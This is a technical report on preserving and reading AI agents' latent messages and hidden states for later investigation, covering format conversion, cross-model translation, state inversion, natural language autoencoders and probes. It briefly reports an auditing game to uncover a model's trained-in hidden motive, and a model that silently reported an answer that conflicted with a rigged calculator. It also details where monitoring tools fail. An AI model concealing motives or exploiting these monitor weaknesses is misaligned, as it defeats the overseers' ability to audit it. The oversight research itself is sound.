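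The significant properties of a hidden-state record, meaning those a conversion must preserve, depend on why the record is being kept. If the receiving model must repeat the same choice, the conversion must preserve the message's effect on that model. If investigators want to use a probe, the conversion must preserve what the probe measures. A conversion can preserve one without the other, so an archive should test both while the original still works. Nearly every conversion also changes the record's hash, which makes it harder to prove the record is genuine.

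### Changing the model's file format

The mildest conversion changes only the model's file, not the latent message. ONNX, the exchange format for trained models, describes a model as a network of standard operations and its weights, so any program that implements those operations can run it. The petrifyML tool converts physicists' models into ONNX or into plain C++ or Python.

Buckley and colleagues measured how much these conversions change a model's output. The ONNX versions differed from the originals by less than one part in a million, and the plain-code versions matched them exactly. But most of these models were only a few megabytes. The benchmark also left out ATLAS's own format, because the original software is almost impossible to run outside the experiment's computing environment. Outsiders therefore need conversions from this format most, but these are also the hardest to check.

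An error of one part in a million could matter for latent steps, though it wouldn't for most text. If each step multiplied existing errors by 1.1, an error of that size would grow to about 0.2% over 80 steps. A language model running in 16-bit arithmetic would probably start with a much larger error.

Buckley and fellow physicists have doubts about ONNX over the long term because its developers serve companies that want to move models between today's platforms, rather than archives that want a model to give the same answer decades from now. The physicists want someone to monitor whether ONNX models still behave the same as the software around them changes. Files that use older versions of the ONNX operations should keep working in future releases, so an archive would do well to avoid the newest version.

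Software can drop support for a format even if it is simple and readable. ATLAS physicists once used a format called lwtnn, which stores a network as plain text and needs very little other software. Rivet, a program for rerunning collider analyses, supported lwtnn for a while but dropped it as its use declined. ATLAS had published only one network in that format.

A careful conversion of a language model can keep the weights exactly and specify the operations. It doesn't normally fix the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and the exported file may omit the tokenizer and the chat template. An exported model usually takes token IDs as input, whereas a latent step supplies a vector, so archivists have to export a version that accepts both.

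### Changing the number precision

Some changes of number format lose no information. A bfloat16 number is the first half of a standard 32-bit number, so software can convert it by appending sixteen zero bits. Removing those bits restores the original. An archive might make this conversion because the IEEE 754 standard defines the 32-bit format but not bfloat16. The conversion doubles the size of the data, so a 2.06 GB cache grows to 4.12 GB.

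Converting bfloat16 to float16 is riskier, although the file stays the same size. Most ordinary values convert exactly because float16 stores more significant digits, but its range is much smaller. A very small number such as 10<sup>−10</sup> becomes zero, and 70,144, which is valid in bfloat16, becomes infinity. A single infinity in a cache can invalidate every calculation that uses that value.

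Rounding to 8 bits halves the file and always risks some loss. Suppose the largest number in a group is 12.7. With 127 steps on each side of zero, each step is 0.1, so 3.14 becomes 3.1 and 0.04 becomes 0. The rounded numbers may be good enough for a probe that looks for a strong signal, but the rounding could easily change a close decision.

Higher precision can also make a replay less faithful. If an archive widens the weights and then runs the whole model in 32-bit arithmetic, the model skips the roundings that took place in 2026. Its results are more accurate but differ from the ones the receiver acted on. The archive can store wider numbers as long as the replay still rounds where the original did.

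Buckley and colleagues had a related problem with lwtnn, which calculates in 64 bits. Their converter can produce a 64-bit ONNX file, but some physics programs accept only 32-bit inputs. An archive may have to choose between a file that keeps the original precision and one that common software can open.

### Turning the state into text at deposit

An archive could have a verbalizer describe each latent message when it arrives, and keep the description instead of the numbers. A 200-word description takes up about a kilobyte, compared with 2.06 GB for the full cache in the sample manifest. It can be read without an accelerator for as long as people can read English. Of the four conversions, this one comes closest to following CCSDS's advice to write down what data means in a form people can read.

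The drawback is that the description preserves only one reading, made with 2026 tools. Suppose the planner's state encoded a strong preference for supplier A and a doubt about A's delivery date, but the verbalizer wrote only "supplier A is cheaper". Nobody could recover the doubt from that description in 2036, even with much better tools. Verbalizers also sometimes invent facts, and later readers would have nothing to check them against.

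Even a message written by the sender itself can leave out what the receiver needs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, tested receivers that had only the sender's message and never saw the question. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, receivers got 19% to 57% right from a text message and 82% to 91% from a translated KV cache. The text could presumably have done much better if the sender had copied out the question, so the gap reflects how models summarise more than the limits of language. A verbalizer also has to choose what to leave out, and it has to do so without access to the investigator's later questions.

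A description also can't replace the message in a replay. Researchers could give the receiver the text and see whether it makes the same choice, but a different choice wouldn't show which part of the original state the text had left out. It makes more sense to store a description alongside the numbers, to help people search thousands of records. If the archive can't afford to keep the numbers, a description is still much better than nothing.

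### Translating the state for a newer model

The most ambitious conversion turns the state into one that a newer model could have produced. An investigator could then give the message to a model that still runs, or examine it with tools built for that model. The usual way to train such a translator needs both models:

1. Choose a set of texts and run both models on every one.
2. Save both models' states, matching the positions where their tokens end at the same character.
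3. For a KV cache, undo the rotation that marks word order in the keys.
4. Adjust the translator until its output for each old state is as close as possible to the new model's state for the same text.
5. If the new model has to act on the messages, continue training until it also gives good answers from translated states.

Heo and colleagues needed only the first four steps. They fitted linear maps on 500 text sequences of 1,024 tokens each, which took 47 to 87 minutes on eight H100s. On five benchmarks, the best pair of models kept 98% of the accuracy that the larger model had when it read the text itself. The worst pair kept 42%, and guessing would achieve much of that. Accuracy fell most on arithmetic. With a cache translated from an 8-billion-weight Llama to a 70-billion-weight one, the larger model kept 94% of its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but only 18% on GSM8K,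 the arithmetic test. Using a more flexible network instead of linear maps recovered accuracy on HellaSwag for the two worst pairs.

The two models in each of these pairs came from the same family, such as two sizes of Qwen3. An archive has to be converted between models that differ much more, from a 2026 model to whatever people use in 2036.

Chen and colleagues used all five steps and tested the situation an archive would face, in which the new model has only the translated cache. Across six pairings of Qwen3 models, receivers scored 64% to 82% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 53% to 65% on medical exam questions that the translator hadn't trained on. Results were weaker between model families. Caches translated from Mistral 7B to Qwen3-4B did better than text on the three types of problem used in training, but worse on the other three.

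Most other translators need the new model to have read the old model's input. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) shrank the Cache-to-Cache translator by compressing keys and values through a shared bottleneck. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as sender and Qwen3-0.6B as receiver, their 107 MB version averaged 32.9% on four multiple-choice tests, compared with 29.1% for Cache-to-Cache at 956 MB and 23.6% for the receiver alone. A 13 MB version averaged 31.3%. Rossi and colleagues also built a version for agents with different inputs, but tested it only between two copies of one model.

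| Translator | Tested on | Size | Must the new model read the old input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache-to-Cache | Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B | 956 MB | Yes |
| Latent Cache Flow | The same pair | 13 to 107 MB | Yes |
| Heo and colleagues | Six pairs within three families | 4 to 12 GB | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Six Qwen3 pairs; Mistral to Qwen3 | About 600 MB for a 4B receiver | No |
| XKV | Qwen, Gemma and Llama | 1 to 10 million weights | No, but it needs a prompt of its own |

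High scores can be misleading when the new model has read the input, because it may hardly need the cache. Chen and colleagues showed this by sending caches between two copies of Qwen3-4B and erasing parts of them. When the receiver also had the question, it got 88% of GSM8K problems right with only 10 of the cache's 288 groups of keys and values left. Without the question, its accuracy stayed low even with 150 groups left. In the same paper, Cache-to-Cache scored at most 3% on MATH-500 when the receiver hadn't seen the question.

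In tests by Liu and colleagues, XKV scored 2.6 points higher on average than a version of Latent Cache Flow that they had extended to work between different models. But XKV's correction also depends on what the new model has just read. Every new prompt would produce a different translation, so an archive couldn't translate a message once and store the result.

### Hidden states and newer tools

Systems like Interlat send hidden states instead of caches. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) trained translators for hidden states between 42 pairs of models with 1 to 8 billion weights. The method, MATCHA, lets each layer of the new model draw on several layers of the old one. On new prompts, the correct state ranked first 81% to 85% of the time, compared with 69% to 76% for the best method with a fixed pairing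 of layers.

Sudakov and colleagues also took a probe that detects hallucinations in one model and used it on states translated from another. An archive could use the same approach to examine old states with probes developed years later. But MATCHA needs the old model's states at every layer, and an Interlat message contains only those from the last layer.

The last layer may be the easiest to translate on its own. *Ventriloquist LLMs*, a 2026 paper on linear maps between models, used about 1.55 million matched token positions to connect Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. It reports that a linear map worked at the last layer but at no shallower one.

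Latent steps are a problem for all these methods because the translators learned from states that came from text. Researchers can run both models on the same written sentence, but a latent step has no words they can give the new model. They could let both models take 80 latent steps after the same prompt, but the 30th step in one may not correspond to the 30th step in the other. A translator trained on text might still work on latent steps, but these papers don't test that.

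### How the loss accumulates

An archive that always translates from the latest version will translate a translation each time a model becomes obsolete. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, gives a rough idea of the damage. Suppose each translation has a similarity of 0.98 to the version it was made from, or an angle of about 11.5 degrees.

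If the errors are random, each one is nearly at right angles to the others, since a space with thousands of dimensions has so many directions available. The similarities then multiply. After five translations,

0.98<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.90

If every error turns the vector the same way, the angles add up instead:

5 × 11.48° ≈ 57.4°, and cos 57.4° ≈ 0.54

Real errors probably fall between these extremes. They are unlikely to be completely random, because a translator that minimises average error tends to make unusual states look more ordinary. If each translator does this, an unusual state becomes a little more ordinary with each translation.

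A similarity of 0.98 is also optimistic. On the best pair Heo and colleagues tested, the linear map accounted for 79% of the variation in the new model's keys and 65% of the variation in its values. These figures correspond to similarities of roughly 0.89 and 0.81 after subtracting the average. Five translations of that quality would reduce the similarity to about 0.55 for the keys and 0.34 for the values, even if the errors were random.

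Yet the same pair kept 98% of its accuracy, so similarity is a poor guide to what a translation preserves. The Llama translators fitted their training data well, but translating from the small model to the large one kept 94% of HellaSwag accuracy, while translating in the other direction kept 37%. Heo and colleagues attribute such differences to where the errors fall, since a small error in a direction that strongly affects attention can do more damage than a large error in a direction that barely affects it. Errors like these might remove a detail an investigator needs, such as a supplier's name.

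The closest thing to a test of repeated translation is a conversation that switched back and forth between two sizes of Qwen3. Over ten turns, the gap to the model's normal score widened by a total of 1.7 percentage points in one direction and by about 0.33 points per turn in the other. This is much easier than converting a record through five generations of models, because the questions were simple and each turn added fresh text.

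An archive can avoid accumulating conversion errors by keeping the original state and translating directly from it every time. Buckley and colleagues similarly warn against a "baroque chain of conversions" for physics models. Direct translation needs states from the old model, but the old model doesn't have to run in 2036 if someone saved enough texts with the states it produced from them. Any future model can process the same texts to produce its own states to match with the old ones.

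The files would be fairly large. Heo and colleagues used every fourth position from their 500 sequences, or about 128,000 positions. Cache entries for that many positions would take up 42 GB for the 70-billion-weight model in the sample manifest, less than a third of the space for its weights. For one pair of models, 50 sequences worked nearly as well, which would reduce the total to about 4 GB. The texts should resemble what the agents discussed, because accuracy on HellaSwag fell by about 5 points when the researchers trained a translator on computer code instead of general web text.

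### When the original model is already lost

If the weights are gone and nobody saved any pairs, the only evidence left is the distances and angles between the archived states. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that this can be enough to convert text embeddings. A text embedding is a single vector that a specialised model computes for a whole passage, usually so that a search engine can find similar passages.

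Their method, vec2vec, starts with a pile of vectors from an unknown model and another from a known model, computed from different texts. It learns to translate by meeting several conditions at once:

- A second network, which tries to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, should fail.
- A vector translated into the other space and back should return to where it started.
- Vectors that were close together before translation should still be close afterwards.

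With a million vectors from each model, the translations had cosine similarities of 0.74 to 0.92 with the correct vectors. The correct vector was the nearest of 8,192 candidates at least 82% of the time. Jha and colleagues then used a standard tool to reconstruct text from translated embeddings of 50 company emails. For the best pair of models, the reconstructions revealed some information from 80% of the emails, including names and dates, as judged by a language model.

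The method was much less reliable on medical records, which differ from the Wikipedia passages in its training data. For one pair of models, the average similarity was still 0.82, but the correct vector ranked first only 1% of the time. The translator placed the vectors in roughly the right region but did not distinguish one patient's record from another's. An investigator would learn almost nothing from such a translation about the content of a particular message.

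It also needs a lot of data. With 10,000 vectors from the unknown model, the correct match came first 1% of the time, and with 50,000 it came first 81% of the time. At 80 latent steps per message, 50,000 vectors would take 625 messages, which a busy service would have within a day. The folder of 80 vectors from a single run is far too small. Training is also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. An archivist would have to pick a result without knowing the correct answers.

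Researchers have since tried to make such methods simpler and more reliable. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) uses linear transformations for the same task. *From Pairwise to Collective* (2026) uses a collection of models, because searches between only two models can fail. This approach would be hard to use for a lost model, since the archive has states from only that model. *Platonic Reasoning* (2026) almost works without paired examples, but still uses 10 pairs to fit its final linear map. Saving even a few pairs may therefore be worthwhile, although 10 would hardly be enough for a whole KV cache.

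The methods in these papers translate vectors that each represent a whole text, image or similar item. Nobody seems to have published a demonstration of unpaired translation for a language model's hidden states or KV caches. Latent steps would probably be the hardest case, because vec2vec needs a second collection with roughly the same kind of content, and nobody knows which of a newer model's states would match another model's latent steps.

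### What users of old embedding models have to do

Companies that search their documents with text embeddings already face this problem whenever an embedding model is replaced. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) warns that vectors from different models, or even from two versions of the same model, can't be mixed in one database. Every stored document has to be run through the new model. With OpenAI's embedding models, that costs $20 or $130 per billion tokens, depending on the model, but very large collections can take days.

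*Drift-Adapter* (2025) proposes postponing conversion with a small trained map that translates each new search query into the old model's space, so the old vectors can stay in place. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, tested five kinds of map and found that nearly all of them gave worse results than keeping the old model. In one typical upgrade, the old model found 83% of the relevant passages and the new one 88%, but the best map reached only 64% of the new model's score. Maps beat the old model on only one pair of models, two sizes of the same Qwen3 embedding model, and the gain was too small to matter.

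Zhao and colleagues found a better stopgap, in which the old model picks out likely passages and the new model ranks them. But the old model must process each new query, so the method stops working when a commercial provider switches that model off. Every strategy they tested required re-encoding all the documents before the old index could be retired, so reusing old vectors only changed when that work was done.

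These companies can recover because they still have the documents. An archive can do the same for the positions in a latent message that correspond to tokens, by giving the text to a newer model. Latent steps have no text to reprocess. The archive could run the newer model on the planner's original prompt for 80 latent steps, but those steps would record what the newer model computed in 2036 rather than what the planner sent in 2026.

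## What can be read out of a stored state

Suppose an archive has kept everything in the sample manifest, and an investigator in 2036 can run the planner and the critic again. The investigator wants to know what the planner's message contained and whether it affected the critic's choice. For positions that correspond to a token, the investigator can determine exactly what the message contained.

### Recovering text from hidden states

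Two different texts practically never give a transformer the same hidden state. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved this by treating the hidden state at a text's last position as a function of the model's weights:

1. Every operation in the model is smooth in a strong sense (real-analytic), so the squared distance between the states of two texts is also a smooth function of the weights.
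2. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights so thin that it has no volume.
3. It isn't zero everywhere, because one can construct weights that give the two texts different states.
4. A model that starts from random weights therefore has zero probability of landing in that set, and ordinary training doesn't move it there.

The proof doesn't quite cover real models, because computers round numbers. Nikolaou and colleagues also made about 5 billion comparisons between the states of different prompts and found no two that were identical.

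Someone with the weights can work back from the states to the text with an algorithm called SIPIT, which needs the hidden states of one layer at every position. It tries tokens at the first position until the model produces the stored state, keeps the token that matched, and moves on to the second position. If the text is "The pump failed" and SIPIT has already recovered "The pump", only "failed" will reproduce the third state. To save time, it uses the model's gradients to decide which tokens to try first.

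SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from the states of GPT-2 Small. It took 28 seconds on average, compared with 65 minutes when it tried tokens in random order. It also made no mistakes on 4-bit versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, while trying only about 0.2% of the vocabulary. The method can tolerate small errors in the states. For example, if the two closest candidate tokens give states that are 0.6 apart, it still finds the right one as long as the error is below 0.3.

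Recovering ten tokens from the Llama model's states took 549 seconds. At that rate, the 6,210 token positions in the sample manifest would take about four days. An investigator who has the token IDs can run the model once and compare the states, so recovery is mainly useful when the text log is missing. For example, if the operator of an Interlat system kept the sender's prompt but lost the written plan, the investigator could probably recover the plan word for word from a full-length message.

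An archive can't anonymise a user's prompt by deleting the text and keeping the states. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that storing hidden states is in effect storing the user's exact words and should carry the same legal duties.

### Why latent steps give no text

SIPIT works because the token it is looking for belongs to a finite vocabulary. A latent step's input generally matches no token's embedding, so SIPIT would search the whole vocabulary without finding a match. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that language models are invertible only when their inputs are restricted to real tokens. If any vector is allowed as input, someone can search for one that reproduces the output, but it may be nothing like the original input. Even a search that recovered the original would yield only a vector, which the archive already has if it saved the input of each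 latent step.

The investigator can get some words out of a latent step by multiplying its last-layer hidden state by the output matrix *W*<sub>out</sub>, as the model does when it writes text. This shows which tokens the planner would have been likely to write at that point. If the result were 46% "cheaper", 31% "late" and a scatter of other words, it would suggest that the planner was weighing price against delivery. The method needs no training and very little computation. However, it shows only candidates for the next word, and a state can hold much more than that. It may also work less well on a sender like the one in compressed Interlat, because that sender was trained to produce states for another model to use.

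### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a tool that describes a hidden state in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to work as a pair. The first is a verbalizer, which writes a description of the state, and the second is a reconstructor, which tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. They work as follows:

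1. The software takes a hidden state *h* from a middle-to-late layer of the model under study and scales it to length 1.
2. It puts *h* into the verbalizer's prompt, in the place of a special token's embedding. The verbalizer then writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one *h* came from, processes the description. A trained linear map turns its last hidden state into a guess, *ĥ*.
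4. Training reduces the squared distance ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they led to a good guess.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which compares the error with that of always guessing the average state. If the average state gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor gives 0.15, the score is

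1 − 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.7

An untrained copy has never received a middle-layer state as input, so it writes nonsense when given one. The researchers therefore began with a warm start, in which they cut off texts at random points, had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each one, and trained both copies on pairs of summaries and hidden states. The score was about 0.3 to 0.4 after this stage and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

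The method needs no labels, so nobody has to know in advance what a state contains. It could in principle train on latent steps, but the warm start needs text to summarise, which latent steps lack. The published autoencoders were all trained on states that models produced while processing text.

### What the descriptions revealed

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the tool to investigate Claude models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model replied, which led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked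 out the answer beforehand, and a separate method for tracing the computation supported this.

The reconstructor also lets researchers test a description by experiment. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet, the descriptions suggested that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the references to rabbits into references to mice, reconstructed a state from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's real state. At sufficient strength, this changed the rhyme about half the time. An investigator could similarly edit the description of a planner's message from "supplier A is cheaper" to "supplier B is cheaper" and check whether the critic's choice changes. If it did, that would be evidence about the message's causal role, but a failed attempt would prove little.

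Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter summary of the work, gives results from an auditing game in which an AI auditor had to discover a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. The new tool raised the auditor's success rate from less than 3% to between 12% and 15%, so the auditor still failed in most attempts.

The choice of layer mattered in this game. Descriptions from just below the model's midpoint mentioned the hidden motive, while those from two-thirds of the way up mentioned only some of the behaviour it caused. An archive that kept states from a single layer could easily have kept the wrong one. The KV cache covers every layer but doesn't contain the hidden states. In the 70-billion-weight model from the sample manifest, each layer's cache entry has 2,048 numbers per position and the hidden state has 8,192, so an investigator can't in general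 recover the state from the entry. To get hidden states that a verbalizer can read, the investigator has to rerun the planner on the stored token IDs and input vectors.

Describing every latent state in a single message is practical. A message with 80 latent steps needs at most 40,000 tokens of description, at 500 tokens per step. Anthropic considers the tool that writes these descriptions impractical to run on every token of a long transcript, so nobody is likely to describe all of an archive's holdings this way.

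### False statements in the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the descriptions often contain invented details. One attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a prompt that contained nothing like it. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even as the descriptions became more informative. General themes were more reliable than details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared at several neighbouring positions. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes and check specific claims against the original text.

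A latent step has no text to check a description against, so an investigator has to rely on repetition. If the descriptions of 30 consecutive steps all mention a late delivery, that is better evidence than a single mention, but neighbouring steps may have similar states, so the verbalizer may make the same mistake each time.

Investigators might prefer to ask a direct question, such as whether the planner doubted the delivery date. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained verbalizers to answer questions about a state, but simple rewording changed the scores by up to 10%. They also found invented answers harder to spot, because the question suggests a plausible answer.

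Another group tested how far the descriptions depend on the summaries used in the warm start. They repeated Anthropic's recipe on Qwen2.5-7B with a fifth of the documents and changed only the summaries. When they ended every summary with a demand that Carthage be destroyed, further training removed the demand from the descriptions within 100 of 780 iterations. The demand evidently wastes space, because a sentence that appears in every description doesn't help tell one state from another.

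They then told Claude to make the summaries false but related to the text. After training, this version explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for the normal one. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims that both versions made about 1,000 new texts. Only 0.7% of the claims from the version with false summaries were true, compared with 7.6% from the normal version, which had started at 21%. For Anthropic's larger autoencoder for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes and 24% of claims about details were true. Yet it explained less of the variance than the small one, so the variance explained is a poor guide to how far to trust a description.

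### What a good reconstruction proves

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a description can identify a hidden state without being true. The reconstructor needs words that distinguish one state from many others, and false words can do that if they are consistently close to the truth. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, removing true claims worsened the reconstruction more than removing false ones, and removing related false claims worsened it more than removing unrelated ones. The critique takes this as a sign that closeness to the subject matters more than truth. It also points out that the test covered only claims about the input text, and not claims about what the model was planning or suspecting, which matter most in an audit.

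*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes a related conjecture. Training rewards words that distinguish one state from another, but it may never reward a true account of a state over a false one. If someone changes one fact in a long description, the reconstructor may return nearly the same vector.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reversed individual claims in descriptions from a Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder, 1,517 of them on ordinary web text, and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, cites Dingeto's finding that reconstruction does not constrain most individual claims. A description with "supplier A is cheaper" could then score about as well as one with "supplier B is cheaper", and the score would provide no evidence about the choice.

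*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) identifies a mathematical reason for some of this. The best guess under squared error is the average of all the states that fit a description. For example, one number in the state might average 2 across all states described as "comparing suppliers". Adding "and undecided" might narrow its possible values to 0 and 4, while adding "and decided" might narrow them to exactly 2. Both groups average 2, so the reconstructor's guess stays the same and the verbalizer gets no reward for the extra words, even though an investigator would want them. When the researchers repeated the recipe on three open models, false claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

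The descriptions are still useful, as the Russian case shows. An investigator can use them to decide what to look for, but needs a probe, an experiment or other evidence to confirm it.

### Probes and repeated readings

A probe answers a narrower question than a verbalizer, such as whether the planner's state indicates that it expects a late delivery. In its simplest form, it multiplies each number in the state by a trained weight, adds up the results, and checks whether the total is above zero. With weights of 0.5 and −0.25, the state (2.00, 3.99) gives

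0.5 × 2.00 − 0.25 × 3.99 = 0.0025

so the probe reports a late delivery. If another accelerator computes the state as (2.00, 4.01), the total is −0.0025 and the answer changes. Sinha saw this happen in tests of monitors for AI agents that use tools. In an initial set of 60 cases, two borderline ones changed when the same probe ran in bfloat16 on a different accelerator. An archive should therefore save the score as well as the yes-or-no answer, so that a later reader can see which cases were close.

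Sinha's verbalizer produced different descriptions of the same state on different runs because it picks its words at random from the likely ones. Investigators would do better to generate ten or twenty descriptions, save them all with their random seeds, and count how often each claim appears, though even a claim that appears in every description may be false.

Sinha also records a hash of the prompt and a provenance label for each state. One label means that the state came from the exact text the model had processed, and another means that someone rebuilt the prompt from other records. These records exposed an error early in the project. The prompts used to capture the states included information about the attack and the action the agent was about to take, which gave away the answer and made the monitors look better than they were. An investigator who reconstructs a prompt years after an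 accident could easily make the same mistake, so an archive needs to mark which states it stored at the time and which it recomputed.

### What latent messages contain

The studies above used states from ordinary text. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examined a system of four agents that exchange hidden states while working on mathematics, multiple-choice science questions and programming. Simple linear classifiers could almost perfectly identify the type of task a state came from and the agent that produced it. The states also contained information about whether the answer was correct, most of it in the middle layers.

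Much of this would be of little help to an investigator, who already knows the task and the sender from the log. The signal about correctness was just as strong when a single model worked alone, so it didn't come from the collaboration. The agents' states largely contained the same information, and most of the available space was effectively unused. The analysis attributes the apparent richness of the messages to the underlying model. Having so little distinct content would make an archive easier to search, but it also makes it unclear whether the receivers use the messages at all.

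### Whether the receiver used the message

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested this on LatentMAS by replacing messages just before they reached the receiver. For each question, the receiver got one of four things: the real message, no message, a message the sender had produced for a different question in the same test, or a message the receiver had made for itself with the same amount of computing. Everything else stayed the same. The effect of communication on accuracy then splits exactly into two parts:

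real − none = (unrelated − none) + (real − unrelated)

The last term is the value of the message's own content. The agents were Qwen3 models with 4 or 8 billion weights, and each sender took 40 latent steps. Effects are in percentage points.

| Test | Model | Overall effect | Effect of an unrelated message | Value of the right content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
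| GSM8K | 8B | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500 | 8B | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 4B | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge | 8B | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

In the first row, receiving a message lowered the model's performance and the right content made up for most of the loss, so communication appears to have almost no effect overall. On MATH-500, more than half of each gain remained when the message was about a different problem. Zhang and Emu list extra computation and reused context among the possible reasons for gains that don't depend on content.

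Each test had only 40 to 100 questions. For the 4-billion-weight model on MATH-500, the 95% confidence interval for the value of the content runs from 0.42 to 12.50 points, and on ARC-Challenge none of the effects is distinguishable from zero. The receiver's own message did about as well as the sender's on GSM8K with the smaller model, but the sender's message did 10 points better on MATH-500 with the larger model, so a second agent can still be useful.

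*Draft-KV* (Wu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) swapped messages in the same way and found that receivers used the content even less. In Cache-to-Cache, communication raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge by 15.44 points, but giving the receiver another question's message lowered it by only 0.42. Across five combinations of method and test, including LatentMAS on GSM8K, the right message never beat a swapped one by more than 0.60 points. This conflicts with the 5.17 points that Zhang and Emu found for LatentMAS on GSM8K with a model of the same size. Differences in settings or the small samples may explain the gap. Both teams conclude that a higher score doesn't prove that the receiver used what the sender sent.

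An investigator can use the same experiment to study one particular run, which an average can't explain. The investigator replays the critic's decision with the real message, then with messages that the planner sent about other purchases. If the critic chooses supplier A every time, the planner's message probably wasn't the reason, but if the choice changes, the message's content mattered. For this, an archive should keep some unrelated messages of similar length from the same sender. If the final agent samples its words at random, the investigator needs to replay the decision several times with each message.

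The investigator can then find out which part of the message mattered. Zhang and Emu propose starting with an unrelated message and restoring pieces of the real one. Let *D* be how strongly the receiver favours one answer over another, measured as a difference in log-probability. The contribution of a piece is

(*D*<sub>restored</sub> − *D*<sub>unrelated</sub>) / (*D*<sub>real</sub> − *D*<sub>unrelated</sub>)

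Suppose *D* is 2.0 with the real message and 0.5 with the unrelated one. If restoring only latent steps 30 to 40 raises *D* from 0.5 to 1.7, those steps account for 1.2 / 1.5, or 80%, of the effect, so the investigator would know to read them most carefully.

### How reading tools age and improve

A verbalizer or probe falls out of use along with its model, as developers stop maintaining the tool, the people who understood its errors move on, and research shifts to newer models. A tool can also fit poorly because the operator had fine-tuned the model (trained it a little further for a particular job). *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested verbalizers on twelve fine-tuned models that hinted at a secret word without writing it. Without retraining, the verbalizers named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. At that rate, they can find a secret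 that influences a whole conversation, but they could easily miss something present in only a few latent steps.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) also reused autoencoders on lightly fine-tuned models. Reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest of the four models. Since accidents are more likely to involve large models than small ones, archivists would be unwise to assume that a tool for the public version of a model will work on an operator's own version.

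Investigators also benefit from later research, because a state stored in 2026 can be read with methods from 2036. The original autoencoder describes one position at one layer. Six months later, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) extended it to combine several positions and layers, handle long transcripts and produce fewer false claims. These changes improved results on tests that resemble real audits, such as detecting that a model has silently made something up. But while every test result improved early in training, some of the auditing results got worse when training went on for too long.

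These later tools need the old model's weights, because both halves of an autoencoder start as copies of the model and the training states come from running it on new text. Training is expensive today because it requires reinforcement learning on two full models, but archivists can postpone it until someone has a reason to read the messages, when it will probably cost less.

A new tool would be easier to trust if the archive also kept some messages with known content. An operator could run the planner on invented cases, such as one whose instructions mention that supplier B is about to go bankrupt, and save the latent steps. A tool developed later should be able to find the bankruptcy in them. This wouldn't catch every false claim, but it would test the tool on latent steps, which a test on ordinary text can't do.

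### Messages designed to be readable

Developers could also make latent messages easier to read when they are sent. In Draft-KV, the system that Wu and colleagues built after their audit, the sender writes a draft answer in text, then sends the keys and values from the draft's positions. A small trained link converts them for the receiver. Both language models stay frozen while the link is trained. In the first stage of training, the receiver has to reproduce the text behind a message without having seen that text, and the later stages continue this task.

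Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 78.04% on a test of general knowledge when it received messages from Qwen3-8B. It scored 37.45% alone and 36.40% with a message meant for a different question, so its gain depended on the message's content. When Wu and colleagues used a smaller sender and sent states from the question instead of the draft, nearly all of the benefit from having the right message disappeared.

An archive of these messages would be much easier to audit, because every transmitted position corresponds to a token and the draft is ordinary text. However, receivers given the states scored 5.85 points higher on average than receivers given the same draft as text, which suggests that the states contain information missing from the text. Draft-KV also loses the main attraction of latent messages, which is speed, so operators who want speed have no reason to choose it. A question took 12.02 seconds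 with Draft-KV, including 11.87 seconds to write the draft, compared with 11.93 seconds in total when the draft was sent as text.

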